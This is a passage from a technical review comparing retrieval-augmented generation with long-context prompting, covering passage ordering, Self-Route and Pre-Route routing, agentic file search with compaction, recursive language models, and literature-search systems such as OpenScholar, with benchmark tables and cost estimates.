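In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) found that passing more text to a model was generally riskier with a better retriever. They compared BM25 keyword search with e5, an embedding model, on questions from Natural Questions. With 40 passages, e5 had a recall (the share of relevant material found) of 90 percent, compared with 73 percent for BM25. Yet as the number of passages grew, accuracy with e5 rose and then fell or leveled off in all four models tested, while accuracy with BM25 mostly kept rising or slipped only a little.

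To find out why, Jin and colleagues gave three models one passage containing the answer and added growing numbers of passages without it, chosen either at random or from the top results of different retrievers. The retrievers' wrong results (hard negatives) hurt the models' answers more when the retriever was better. Gemini 1.5 Pro still answered well with random passages added, but not with hard negatives. A good retriever ranks passages highly because they resemble an answer, so the wrong passages it returns also resemble answers. If the rail operator searched for the door-sensor interval, a good retriever would also return intervals for other trains and other door parts.

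These results are a reason to pass fewer passages to the model when the retriever is good, and to be wary of needle tests with random filler. They are not a reason to use a worse retriever, because the experiment guaranteed that the right passage was present, which removes a strong retriever's main advantage.

As a remedy that needs no training, Jin and colleagues put the highest-ranked passages at the two ends of the prompt and the weakest in the middle, where models had tended to overlook things. With *k* passages, the one ranked *i* goes to position

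$$\text{position}(i)=\begin{cases}(i+1)/2 & \text{if } i \text{ is odd}\\ k+1-i/2 & \text{if } i \text{ is even}\end{cases}$$

so five passages appear in the order 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. For the two small open-weight models tested, this made almost no difference with few passages and helped consistently with many. It relies on a weakness that newer models may not share, since Chroma found no notable effect of position in its needle test in 2025.

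Training the reader model also helped. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions accompanied by retrieved passages, including misleading ones, and accuracy then fell less as passages were added. Accuracy improved further when the models learned to write out which passages were relevant before answering. The benefit partly depended on the retriever. A model trained on BM25's results did better with Contriever than with BGE, another embedding model, while a model trained on e5's results did better with BGE. The choice of retriever is therefore somewhat tied to the reader's training, although training on a mixture of retrievers' results reduced the problem.

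### Keeping passages in document order

Most pipelines sort chunks by relevance, which puts the parts of a story or an argument out of order. *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* (Yu, Xu and Akkiraju, 2024) proposed order-preserving retrieval, or OP-RAG. The retriever selects the same top-k chunks, but the pipeline puts them back in their original order. If the four most relevant chunks of a novel are, in order of relevance, the 9th, 2nd, 11th and 5th, the model receives them as 2, 5, 9, 11.

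Yu and colleagues at Nvidia tested this on novels with Llama 3.1 70B and chunks of 128 tokens. Restoring the chunks' original order made little difference with eight chunks, but it raised the F1 score from 38.4 to 44.4 with 128 chunks and multiple-choice accuracy from 81.2 to 88.7 percent with 192. Llama 3.1 8B did best with 16,000 tokens of text, while the larger 70B model did best with 32,000 or 48,000, depending on the test.

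The main comparison with full text is less convincing. Llama reached an F1 score of 47.3 with OP-RAG and 48,000 tokens, against 34.3 without retrieval. But the novels average almost 200,000 tokens, and without retrieval Llama received only 117,000 on average. Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window held the whole books, scored 43.1. This reduces OP-RAG's lead from 13 points to about 4, and the smaller lead comes from comparing two different models.

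Laitenberger and colleagues tested the same idea a year later under the name DOS RAG, for "document's original structure". They compared it with RAPTOR's tree of summaries and with ReadAgent. In ReadAgent, a language model divides the text into pages, writes a short gist of each, and uses the gists to choose up to six pages to reread in full. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about novels.

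| Retrieved tokens | 1,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOS RAG (document order) | 75.6% | 85.9% | 90.0% | 91.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Same chunks by relevance | 76.2% | 82.6% | 86.0% | 86.9% | 87.8% | 86.6% |
| RAPTOR | 73.8% | 79.0% | 82.4% | 84.4% | 85.0% | 85.9% |

ReadAgent scored 90.3 percent but used 86,000 tokens per question, more than eight times what DOS RAG needed for about the same result. RAPTOR did worse with its summaries than with its chunks alone. Li and colleagues had ranked it first among six retrieval methods, so its advantage there may have come from how it splits or embeds the text. With GPT-4o mini as the reader, DOS RAG peaked at 10,000 tokens instead of 30,000, another sign that stronger readers benefit from more retrieved text.

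Laitenberger and colleagues could compare DOS RAG with full text only on QuALITY, whose stories have 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o scored 91.2 percent with the full story, 90.4 percent with DOS RAG, which supplied up to 8,000 tokens of chunks in document order, and 85.9 percent with the chunks sorted by relevance. A budget of 8,000 tokens covers nearly the whole story, so both pipelines supplied almost the same words, and sorting them by relevance lowered the score by 4.5 points. In Chroma's tests, models found hidden sentences more easily in shuffled text, but questions about a plot evidently depend on its order.

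For a single novel, combining retrieval with long context works best, but the two are still substitutes in the strict sense that each adds less when the other is present. Without the book, a model would probably get 25 to 40 percent of the multiple-choice questions right from guessing and general knowledge. Retrieving 1,500 tokens brings GPT-4o to about 76 percent, and so does filling its window without retrieval, according to *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*. With 30,000 retrieved tokens, it reaches 93 percent. On that estimate, retrieval adds at least 36 points with a short window but only 17 with a long one. The two studies used different prompts, but the difference is hardly large enough to reverse this result.

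All these tests used single documents. A collection of papers or manuals has no natural order, so someone has to choose the order. Sorting by date would suit the rail operator, because the bulletin would then follow the section it amends.

### Self-Route and its expected cost

Google DeepMind's Self-Route first gives the model five retrieved chunks and the question, with an instruction to write "unanswerable" if the chunks don't contain the answer. Any other reply becomes the final answer. If the model writes "unanswerable", the system sends the question again with the full document and uses the second reply as the final answer.

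Let *r* be the number of retrieved tokens, *T* the length of the document and *a* the share of questions that the model answers from the chunks. Every question incurs the first step, and a share of 1 − *a* also incurs the second, so the expected number of input tokens is

$$E=r+(1-a)\,T$$

If Self-Route retrieves 1,500 tokens per query from a 100,000-token document, and 77 percent of queries can be answered from the retrieved text, it uses an average of 1,500 + 0.23 × 100,000 = 24,500 tokens per query, or 24.5 percent of the full text. Self-Route saves tokens whenever *r*, the number of retrieved tokens, is smaller than *aT*, the answerable share of queries multiplied by the document length.

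Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 77 percent of the questions from the chunks, on average over nine datasets, but it still used 38 percent of the tokens. The example assumes a long document, and most of the test documents were short. On the seven LongBench datasets, five chunks made up 17 percent of the full text instead of 1.5 percent. Gemini also rejected 18 percent of the questions, which then required the full text. Together these give 35 percent of the tokens, close to the measured 38.6. The formula also assumes that rejected questions concern documents of average length. On the two sets of novels, the chunks were only about 1 percent of the text, but Gemini accepted 56 and 62 percent of the questions. It needed the whole book for the other two fifths or so, and the token shares were 42 and 33 percent.

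Retrieving more chunks doesn't necessarily use more tokens, because the model then rejects fewer questions. On the LongBench datasets, token use was about the same with one chunk as with five, but it rose to 54 percent of the full text with ten chunks and exceeded the full text with fifty.

Prefix caching removes much of Self-Route's saving. If cached text costs 2.5 percent of the normal rate, as on Claude Fable 5.2, reading the 100,000-token document costs as much as 2,500 fresh tokens, while Self-Route costs as much as 2,075. The saving falls from 75 percent to 17 percent, as long as questions come often enough to keep the cache from expiring.

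Self-Route lost little accuracy overall. GPT-4o scored 0.2 points higher with it than with full text, while using 61 percent of the tokens. Gemini scored 3.3 points lower on average, and 6 and 9 points lower on the two sets of novels.

### Choosing a method before searching

Chen and colleagues proposed Pre-Route, which chooses between retrieval and long context before any search. A language model receives the question, the document's title, type, length and opening lines, and details of the retrieval system. The model works through a list of considerations, such as whether the evidence is likely to be in one place, and picks retrieval if the two methods seem equally good. The researchers also trained a model with only 1.7 billion parameters to imitate these decisions.

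The test on the LaRA benchmark graded answers from 1 to 4, and a large Qwen model made Pre-Route's decisions. The percentages in the table are the shares of questions sent to the full text.

| Model that answers | Always full text | Always retrieval | Self-Route | Pre-Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.46 | 3.32 | 3.39 (41%) | 3.47 (29%) |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 3.51 | 3.33 | 3.34 (34%) | 3.43 (27%) |
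| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.44 | 3.38 | 3.36 (31%) | 3.47 (27%) |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 3.39 | 3.27 | 3.10 (36%) | 3.39 (29%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.13 | 2.70 | 2.22 (34%) | 2.71 (5%) |

Pre-Route did better than Self-Route with every model in the table while sending fewer questions to the full text. The last row also shows that the full text is not the better fallback for a model too weak to handle long prompts, which contradicts an unstated assumption of Self-Route.

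Part of Pre-Route's lead over Self-Route may come from the test. Self-Route's prompt tells the model to give only the answer, while the grading rewards completeness, which could explain why it scored below both fixed methods with Qwen3-30B. On the multiple-choice questions of LongBench v2, where completeness doesn't matter, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B got 50 percent right with either router, although Pre-Route used the full text less often (38 percent of questions, compared with 47). Pre-Route's input on LaRA also included a label for the type of task, which users rarely supply. When Pre-Route received only the document's length and opening lines, its score with DeepSeek-R1 fell from 3.47 to 3.42, which is still above Self-Route but only 0.04 above always using retrieval.

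In *RAGRouter-Bench*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a related choice among four kinds of retrieval and no retrieval, without a full-text option. Their 7,727 questions cover Wikipedia, literature, law and medicine. With DeepSeek-V3 writing the answers, their best trained router led to a correct answer 43.7 percent of the time, compared with 39.1 percent for random choice. A perfect router would have reached 60.8 percent.

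They also report 39.3 percent for the "best" fixed choice, ordinary embedding search, which was the method most often optimal but not the most accurate. A hybrid of embedding search and a search through a network of linked facts beat the best router on three of the four collections. The unweighted average over the four was 45.3 percent for the hybrid and 44.9 for the router. Routing used fewer tokens. On the legal texts, a router reached 33.0 percent with 59,000 tokens per question, including those used to prepare the collection, while the hybrid reached 36.1 percent with 230,000.

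### Recognizing that evidence is missing

Any router has to estimate whether the retrieved text will be enough. Self-Route has the model make this estimate after receiving the chunks. If the model rejects chunks that contain the answer, it uses extra tokens to read the full text unnecessarily. The user gets a worse answer if the model accepts chunks that don't contain the answer, because it then never reads the full text.

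GPT-4o's results support the approach. Sending 43 percent of the questions to the full text was enough to match full-text accuracy, so retrieval must have done about as well as full text on the rest. Gemini accepted more questions for retrieval, which lowered its accuracy on the novels. The Google DeepMind researchers suggest that the companies' different training methods may explain the difference. Each model therefore has to be tested for whether it reliably recognizes missing evidence.

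On LaRA, Self-Route made the right choice only 42 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the model, while always choosing retrieval would have been right 60 to 82 percent of the time. This measure is harsh because Chen and colleagues count retrieval as the right choice whenever both methods give equally good answers, so choosing the full text in those cases counts as an error.

Their examples show both kinds of error. One question was why a girl in a novel repeatedly thinks that her father will "kill" her brother. The chunks mentioned that he had been expelled from school, which looked like a complete answer, but the full answer included his repeated expulsions and his family's high expectations. In another case, the chunks gave the exact time darkness fell, but the model still replied "unanswerable".

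Self-Route did worst on questions that the document doesn't answer, choosing correctly for only 22 percent of them. The right answer is that the document doesn't contain the information, but Self-Route treats that answer as a failed search and loads the full text. The full text may be the worse option for such questions. In the test by Banerjee and colleagues, GPT-5 was much worse at recognizing unanswerable questions when given full papers than when given retrieved paragraphs. Pre-Route chose correctly for 75 percent of the unanswerable questions in LaRA, though the task label may have helped.

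Neither router would be likely to prevent the rail operator from missing the bulletin. Section 7.4 seems to answer the engineer's question completely, so a model that receives only this section has no reason to reply "unanswerable". The engineer is also asking for a single number, which Pre-Route's instructions treat as a typical case for retrieval.

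## Agents that search files and read only parts of them

An agent with access to the rail operator's sixty files could find the bulletin that both routers would miss, because it can use what it has just read to choose its next search. It might search for "door sensor", get nothing useful, then try "door" together with "replace" and find section 7.4, which gives an interval of 36 months. Searching all the files for "7.4" would then return the bulletin that changed the interval to 24. The agent would still have to check for amendments, which an operator can include in its instructions.

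In selective reading, the documents stay in ordinary files. The model searches them for keywords, opens short passages around the matches, takes notes and repeats this until it can answer. This method uses no chunks, embeddings or index. The search program scans every file in full, but only the lines it returns enter the model's context.

### A citation search, step by step

The most extensive test of this method so far is the November 2026 paper by Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia. Their agent works on a command line and issues one command at a time. It can use the standard program grep, which lists every line that contains a given word; doc-read, which opens a passage of 6,000 characters by default and at most 8,000; and a third command that suggests alternative search terms. The researchers instruct the agent not to read whole documents.

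In one recorded run, an agent had to work out which of three research papers, totaling about 138,000 characters, cited which. One paper presented a model called OpenMoE, so the agent searched the other two for that name. The search returned line 279 of the second file, which was the OpenMoE paper's entry in the reference list. After some further checks, the agent opened the first 1,000 of that file's 44,964 characters and found the title, which began with "Lory". That one line and the start of the file were enough to show that the Lory paper cites the OpenMoE paper.

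A long task can still fill the context with commands and results, which compaction is meant to prevent. When the conversation reaches a threshold, such as 12,000 tokens, the software tells the model to stop and write a handover note, then starts a new conversation with only the original task and the note. Belcak and colleagues found that ordinary summaries make poor notes because they give equal weight to everything that happened. The best notes repeated the task almost word for word, listed exact findings and where to find them again, and set out the remaining steps.

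### Nvidia's results on long documents

Belcak and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on seven sets of questions about long texts. The table shows five of the sets, with the agent's context capped at 16,000 tokens. According to the paper, the baseline received each text in full.

| Average score | Opus 4.5, baseline | Opus 4.5, agent | GPT 5.6 Sol, baseline | GPT 5.6 Sol, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
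| LOONG | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
| RULER | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |

The agent matched or beat the baseline in almost every case. It read about as much for a long document as for a short one, so its cost per question hardly depends on the size of the collection. On LOONG, the agent typically needed one compaction per question with Opus and none with GPT.

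LOONG is the most interesting of these tests because its designers meant it to make retrieval fail. *Leave No Document Behind* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the test, which has 1,600 questions about sets of financial reports, court cases and research papers, averaging 11 documents per question. Most questions need evidence from every document, and a conventional retrieval pipeline did badly on them. An agent that can search each document in turn evidently doesn't have the same problem.

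However, LOONG is a weaker test of research support than its source documents suggest. All 400 of its questions on research papers are about which papers cite which, and none are about what the papers found. A citation contains the cited paper's title, so keyword search is close to ideal for finding citations.

The LongBench v2 questions are harder to answer by searching. Bai and colleagues sent a question back for revision if a reviewer with a search tool could answer it within three minutes. With 15 minutes and the same tools, the reviewers answered 53.7 percent of the questions correctly, well below either agent's score.

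### What the baseline received

A stronger baseline would have narrowed the agent's lead, and there are several reasons to think Nvidia's was weak.

Some of the LOONG texts were too long for Claude Opus 4.5's context window. Wang and colleagues count 232 questions with 200,000 to 250,000 tokens of documents, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) gives the model's window as 200,000. Belcak and colleagues don't state whether they shortened these texts or counted the questions as failures. If Opus had scored zero on all 232, its average on the rest would have been 82.0, which is higher than the agent's score. That assumption is extreme, but it means the window limit could account for the agent's whole lead. GPT 5.6 Sol, which accepts about a million tokens, gained only 3.4 points from selective reading.

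The problem is worse on the artificial tests, where the agent's lead is largest. RULER's texts had 256,000 or 500,000 tokens, so none fitted into Opus's window. BABILong, which scatters short facts through the text of books, uses texts of five lengths, from 64,000 to a million tokens. If its 550 questions were spread evenly over these lengths, the texts would total about 216 million tokens, but the baselines processed only 72 million (Opus) and 69 million (GPT).

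AA-LCR avoids this difficulty because each of its 100 questions comes with about 100,000 tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company that designed it. Opus still gained 19 points from selective reading, probably because the agent wrote much more before answering. Its output averaged about 3,000 tokens per question, compared with fewer than 500 for the baseline. On LOONG, the averages were about 4,200 and 190 tokens. Models usually do better on hard questions if they reason in writing first, and the baseline seems to have done very little of that.

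An outside result supports this explanation. Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.5 (Reasoning)*, which reproduces figures from Artificial Analysis, reports that the model scored 74 percent on the same test with reasoning turned on. That is 9 points above Nvidia's baseline and 10 below the agent, so reasoning may explain about half the gap, though the test setups probably differed in other ways too. Newer models do better still, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, a revised version of the test, lists Kimi K3 first, with 88.7 percent.

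The LongBench v2 baseline has a different flaw, which the token counts reveal. The benchmark's texts average 104,000 words, so pasting all 503 into prompts would take about 70 million tokens. Opus's baseline took in 17.6 million new tokens and 263.4 million cached ones. A single call per question would have left almost nothing to read from the cache, whereas an agent resends its growing history with every step. If each of *s* steps adds *m* tokens, then

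$$\text{new}=ms,\qquad \text{cached}=m\,\frac{s(s-1)}{2},\qquad \frac{\text{cached}}{\text{new}}=\frac{s-1}{2}$$

The ratio is 15 for Opus, or about 31 steps per question, and 5 for GPT, or about 11 steps. The baseline therefore also read the files in pieces, so the near-tie on LongBench v2 is between two agents, one with compaction and one without. This is good evidence that compaction does little harm on such questions, but it doesn't measure how well either model would have done with the full text.

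In the study, models with a context of 16,000 tokens answered difficult questions about documents many times that long, and GPT 5.6 Sol did no worse with that limit on any of the seven benchmarks. The study doesn't show that selective reading beats a current model given the whole text and time to reason.

### The savings at list prices

Belcak and colleagues report savings of up to 54 times for Opus and 233 times for GPT. These figures combine the agent's lower token use with their modeled discount for short contexts, which no customer can get. The table separates the two effects, again with a 16,000-token cap. FRAMES is a set of 824 questions that require facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles.

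| | Baseline | Agent, list price | Agent, modeled price | Saving, list | Saving, modeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOONG, Opus | $1,368 | $502 | $100 | 2.7× | 13.6× |
| LOONG, GPT | $1,090 | $423 | $85 | 2.6× | 12.9× |
| AA-LCR, Opus | $52 | $27 | $5 | 2.0× | 9.8× |
| AA-LCR, GPT | $38 | $12 | $2 | 3.2× | 16.2× |
| LongBench v2, Opus | $275 | $185 | $37 | 1.5× | 7.4× |
| LongBench v2, GPT | $79 | $90 | $18 | 0.9× | 4.4× |
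| FRAMES, Opus | $508 | $328 | $66 | 1.5× | 7.7× |
| FRAMES, GPT | $207 | $272 | $54 | 0.8× | 3.8× |

A saving below 1 means the agent cost more. Belcak and colleagues also ran six benchmarks of long tasks, such as programming and web-style research. In these, both versions work as agents, but only one compacts its history. At list prices, compaction made GPT more expensive in 21 of 22 settings. Compaction requires handover notes, which are output tokens and cost five times as much as input tokens, and most of the cached history is lost with each new conversation.

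Even the factor of 2.7 for LOONG may be too high. The paper lists 272.0 million input tokens for both baselines, which looks like an estimate because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models divide text into tokens differently. Wang and colleagues count 176 million tokens in the documents, which would reduce Opus's saving to a factor of 1.8.

The comparison also uses the full input price for every pasted document, which is right for a single question but not for many questions about the same documents. By Nvidia's figures, an average LOONG question costs 31 cents with Opus when it reads selectively and 85 cents when it reads the full text. Reading the same text from the cache would cost about 9 cents. Selective reading is therefore better for occasional questions and for collections that don't fit in the context window, while a cached prompt is cheaper for repeated questions about a small collection.

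### What compaction loses

Compaction discards information, and nobody can know for certain which details a later step will need. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that records a long series of coin tosses. A short summary can't hold every result, so the agent may not be able to answer a later question about a particular toss. They propose saving the full history in a file that the agent can search and read selectively, like any other document.

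On FRAMES, the benchmark closest to ordinary research, compaction lowered scores slightly in all eight settings. Both versions searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so compaction was the only difference. Opus dropped 1.3 to 3.7 points from a baseline of 81.0 percent, depending on the cap, and GPT dropped 1.5 to 3.3 points from 90.2 percent. When an answer combines facts from several articles, the agent may not learn that a detail from the second article matters until it has read the fifth, and by then the summary may have dropped it. A similar failure occurred in Hayashi and Shin's experiment, where the summary dropped a user's request to forget a preference.

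Compaction hurt performance less on software tasks, at least with strong models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public code repositories, Opus solved 70.0 percent with its full history and 68.8 percent with a 16,000-token cap. GPT solved 84.4 percent with its full history and 84.6 percent with the cap. When the agent compacted after every action, Opus solved 70.2 percent and GPT 82.4 percent. The agent's work remains in the files it has changed, so less is lost when its history is compacted, and it can rerun the tests to check the state of the code.

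Smaller models coped less well. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved by compressed versions of five open-weight models.

| Model | 16,000-token cap | 32,000-token cap | 48,000-token cap | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 65.0% | 68.2% | 69.4% | 68.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 67.8% | 73.2% | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0% | 65.8% | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 56.6% | 64.6% | 66.8% | 70.0% |
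| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 3.6% | 40.4% | 49.2% | 53.0% |

Qwen 3 Coder Next's performance collapsed because it writes so much at each step that it had little room to make progress between compactions. It was the least able to work with short contexts, even though it had the most to gain from them, since its serving cost rose most steeply with context length in Nvidia's measurements. But the collapse depended on the task. On a set of 89 command-line tasks, it did slightly better with the tightest cap than with its full history.

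### Repeated searches in novels

*SagaScale* (January 2026) found that full text beats an agent when the text fits in the window, the opposite of Nvidia's conclusion. It has 1,124 questions about 103 novels in English and Chinese, and leaves out any question that at least one of four leading models could answer without the book. The paper compared three methods. Simple retrieval gives the model the three best-matching chunks of 512 tokens. In agentic retrieval, the model writes its own queries, gets three chunks for each and can search up to eight times. The third method puts the whole novel in the prompt.

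The table covers only novels that fit in each model's window, so the rows are based on different questions.

| | Simple retrieval | Agentic retrieval | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning | 49.5% | 64.8% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| o1 | 55.6% | 64.4% | 51.7% |
| **Average of 14 model versions** | **51.5%** | **58.0%** | **62.4%** |

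Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed about the same for novels of every length, while the other models with million-token windows became less accurate as the novels got longer.

The average understates how well models can do with the full text. With a whole novel in the prompt, some models failed to put the answer in the required format, so the grading software couldn't read it. This happened in 31 percent of o1's answers but in fewer than 1 percent of Gemini's. A better prompt or a less strict grader would probably have recovered some of these points.

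On the other hand, *SagaScale*'s agent had much weaker tools than Nvidia's. Its eight searches could return at most 24 chunks, or about 12,300 tokens, which is 5 percent of an average English novel in the set. The agent couldn't open the page before or after a match, or search for an exact name. Laitenberger and colleagues found that accuracy on novels kept rising up to 30,000 retrieved tokens, so the limit probably lowered the agent's accuracy considerably. The two studies also used models from different generations. Because each study put one of the two methods at a disadvantage, their results conflict less than their conclusions do.

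Agentic retrieval still clearly improved on a single search. Of the questions that no model could answer with simple retrieval, at least one model answered 73 percent when it could search repeatedly. DeepSeek-R1 got worse, however, and *SagaScale* offers an explanation based on overconfidence. Suppose that after each search the model gives a correct answer with probability *a*, gives a wrong one with probability *e*, and otherwise searches again. If the steps are independent and the number of searches is unlimited, its accuracy is

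$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}(1-a-e)^i\,a=\frac{a}{a+e}$$

With *a* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.1, a single search gives 30 percent accuracy and repeated searches give 75 percent. If *e* rises to 0.3, single-search accuracy stays the same, but repeated searches give only 50 percent because the model often stops too early with a wrong answer. Real searches aren't independent, since a model that has misunderstood the question will tend to keep misunderstanding it. Still, models that rarely guessed wrong tended to gain more from agentic retrieval. Like Self-Route, an agent needs to recognize when the evidence is still missing.

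### When every line matters

Selective reading relies on most of the text being irrelevant to the question. Suppose the rail operator asks for every pair of documents that contradict each other. The agent can't find contradictions by searching for a keyword, so it would have to read all sixty documents. A model with all sixty in its prompt would have to compare 1,770 pairs while writing one answer.

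*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposed a method for such tasks in which the software stores the entire prompt as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code that cuts the text into pieces and calls a language model on each piece, in a loop if necessary. The code stores the results in other variables, and only a short extract of any printed output returns to the model's context. This continues until the code has assembled the final answer. A loop can start thousands of these calls, whereas an ordinary agent can delegate only a handful of tasks because it has to read each result and decide on its next action.

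Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5 mini processing the pieces. BrowseComp-Plus consists of research questions about 1,000 documents totaling 6 to 11 million tokens. In OOLONG, the model has to classify nearly every line of a 131,000-token text by meaning and count the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, which Zhang and colleagues created, the model has to find all pairs of entries that meet some condition in a text of only 32,000 tokens.

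| Score | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text in the prompt | 0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 agent with BM25 search | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5 with compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.1), text in a file | 84.0 | 48.0 | 6.5 |
| OpenCode (GPT-5), text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, one level | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

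Claude Code and OpenCode are coding agents, which people normally use to write software. On BrowseComp-Plus, where a few documents contain the answer, OpenCode did as well as the recursive method by searching a file. On OOLONG-Pairs, both coding agents failed almost completely, although the text would have fitted into their context windows many times over. The test has only 20 questions, but the difference between 5 and 58 points is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The task was hard because of the number of comparisons, so a longer window wouldn't have helped.

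Zhang and colleagues also ran the coding agents with the text pasted into the prompt. On OOLONG, Claude Code scored 40.2 with pasted text, at $3.43 per question, and 48.0 with a file, at $0.98. When the text was in a file instead of the prompt, OpenCode's score rose from 32 to 52 with GPT-5 but fell from 36 to 24 with Qwen3-Coder. With 50 questions, a few of these points could be luck. Still, the pattern agrees with Nvidia's results, where strong models benefit from having the text in a file and weaker ones may not.

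The recursive method also depends on the model. Qwen3-Coder often wrote faulty code and scored only 23.1 on OOLONG-Pairs. Costs are hard to predict. With one level of recursion, a BrowseComp-Plus question cost $0.99 on average, but the standard deviation was $1.22 because some runs kept searching without finding an answer.

### Coding agents and "RAG is dead"

Coding agents brought selective reading into everyday use. In July 2025, *Q*, a question-and-answer page on engineer Hamel Husain's website, hamel.dev, described Claude Code as an agent that searches for itself instead of relying only on a vector database. Husain isn't one of its developers, but his account fits Zhang and colleagues' test, in which Claude Code answered 84 percent of the questions about 6 to 11 million tokens of documents, far more than its context could hold. Compaction is also widely used. Anthropic's consumer apps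 automatically summarize the earlier parts of long conversations, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

The success of these agents led to the slogan "RAG is dead". According to hamel.dev, the widely shared article behind it made the narrower claim that simple vector search is a poor fit for autonomous coding agents. In *Stop Saying RAG Is Dead*, Husain and Clavié (2025) accept the criticism of what they call the oversimplified version from 2023, in which developers only put documents into a vector database and ranked them by cosine similarity. They object to extending that criticism to retrieval in general, because a model still needs some way of getting the right text.

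Part of the dispute is over what "RAG" means. If it means any method of finding text for a model, then an agent running grep is doing RAG, and the slogan is false by definition. If it means a pipeline with chunks, embeddings and a fixed top-k, the slogan can be tested. In Zhang and colleagues' test, an agent that could search a file freely scored 94 on BrowseComp-Plus, and one with a BM25 retriever scored 51. In *SagaScale*, however, an agent using an embedding search did better than the same search used once. Agents can therefore replace the fixed sequence of steps and still benefit from some retrievers.

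Husain and Clavié argue for developing better retrievers. One of their examples is late interaction, in which the system keeps a separate vector for each token of a document instead of compressing a whole passage into one. They report that late-interaction models with 150 million parameters outperformed conventional retrievers with 7 billion on searches that require reasoning. Another example is a retriever that follows instructions, such as a request for documents that discuss data privacy in metaphors. No keyword search could handle that request, and an agent could use such a retriever alongside grep.

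Their economic argument has held up less well. They wrote that million-token windows don't change the economics of putting everything into every query. That is still true for large collections, but cheaper cached input has since changed the economics for small collections that users query often.

Code is also unusually well suited to keyword search. A function has one name, and every file that calls it has to use that name, so grep finds them all. But writers of prose can use different names for the same thing. If two research groups name the same effect differently, a search for one name won't find the other group's paper unless the agent knows to try both.

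## Long context and retrieval in tools for scientific literature

Someone reviewing the research on a question has to find the relevant papers, read them and cite the right one for each claim. A model with a long context window can do much of the reading, because the papers selected for a review often fit in the window. Finding those papers still requires a search, because the literature is tens of thousands of times larger than the window. Correct citation depends mainly on the model having the papers, whether from a retriever or in a long prompt.

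### The literature against the window

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches 45 million open-access papers, split into 234 million passages of up to 250 words. The passages total at most 58.5 billion words, or about 78 billion tokens, which would fill 78,000 context windows of a million tokens. This is smaller than an estimate based on 10,000 tokens per paper, which would give 450 billion tokens, or 450,000 windows.

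The difference arises mostly because many of the "papers" are only abstracts. OpenScholar's index uses a collection that Soldaini and Lo (2023) describe in *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC) Dataset*. In the version used in OpenScholar's published tests, about 8.3 million of the 39 million documents are full papers, averaging 4,400 words without figures, tables or references. The rest have only a title and abstract, averaging 194 words. So for four out of five papers, a search of this index can't find a detail that the abstract leaves out.

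Even this reduced literature is far too large for long-context prompting. Context windows have grown about 500-fold since GPT-3 and would have to grow another 78,000-fold to hold it. Running the whole index through Gemini 4 Neon in pieces, at $3 per million tokens, would cost about $234,000 per question.

### OpenScholar and PaperQA2

For each question, OpenScholar takes the top 100 passages from its index and adds results from a keyword search and a web search. A reranker scores all of them. For questions that require several papers, the reader model receives the ten best passages, about 3,300 tokens. It drafts an answer with citations and writes up to three comments on the draft. If the comments show that information is missing, the system searches again. Finally, the model checks that every claim that needs a citation has one.

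The table gives results for 100 computer science questions, with answers graded against experts' lists of what a good answer should contain. Citation F1 combines how many claims have proper support with how many citations are relevant.

| | Correctness, model alone | Correctness, simple retrieval | Correctness, OpenScholar | Citation F1, model alone | Citation F1, simple retrieval | Citation F1, OpenScholar |
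|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 26.1 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.9 | 48.5 | 52.5 | 0.0 | 24.5 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 52.4 | 57.7 | 0.1 | 31.1 | 39.5 |

The 8B model in the OpenScholar columns also had extra training for the task. Much of the improvement in citations came from the reranker. Without it, citation F1 fell from 47.9 to 28.2 for the 8B model and from 39.5 to 22.9 for GPT-4o.

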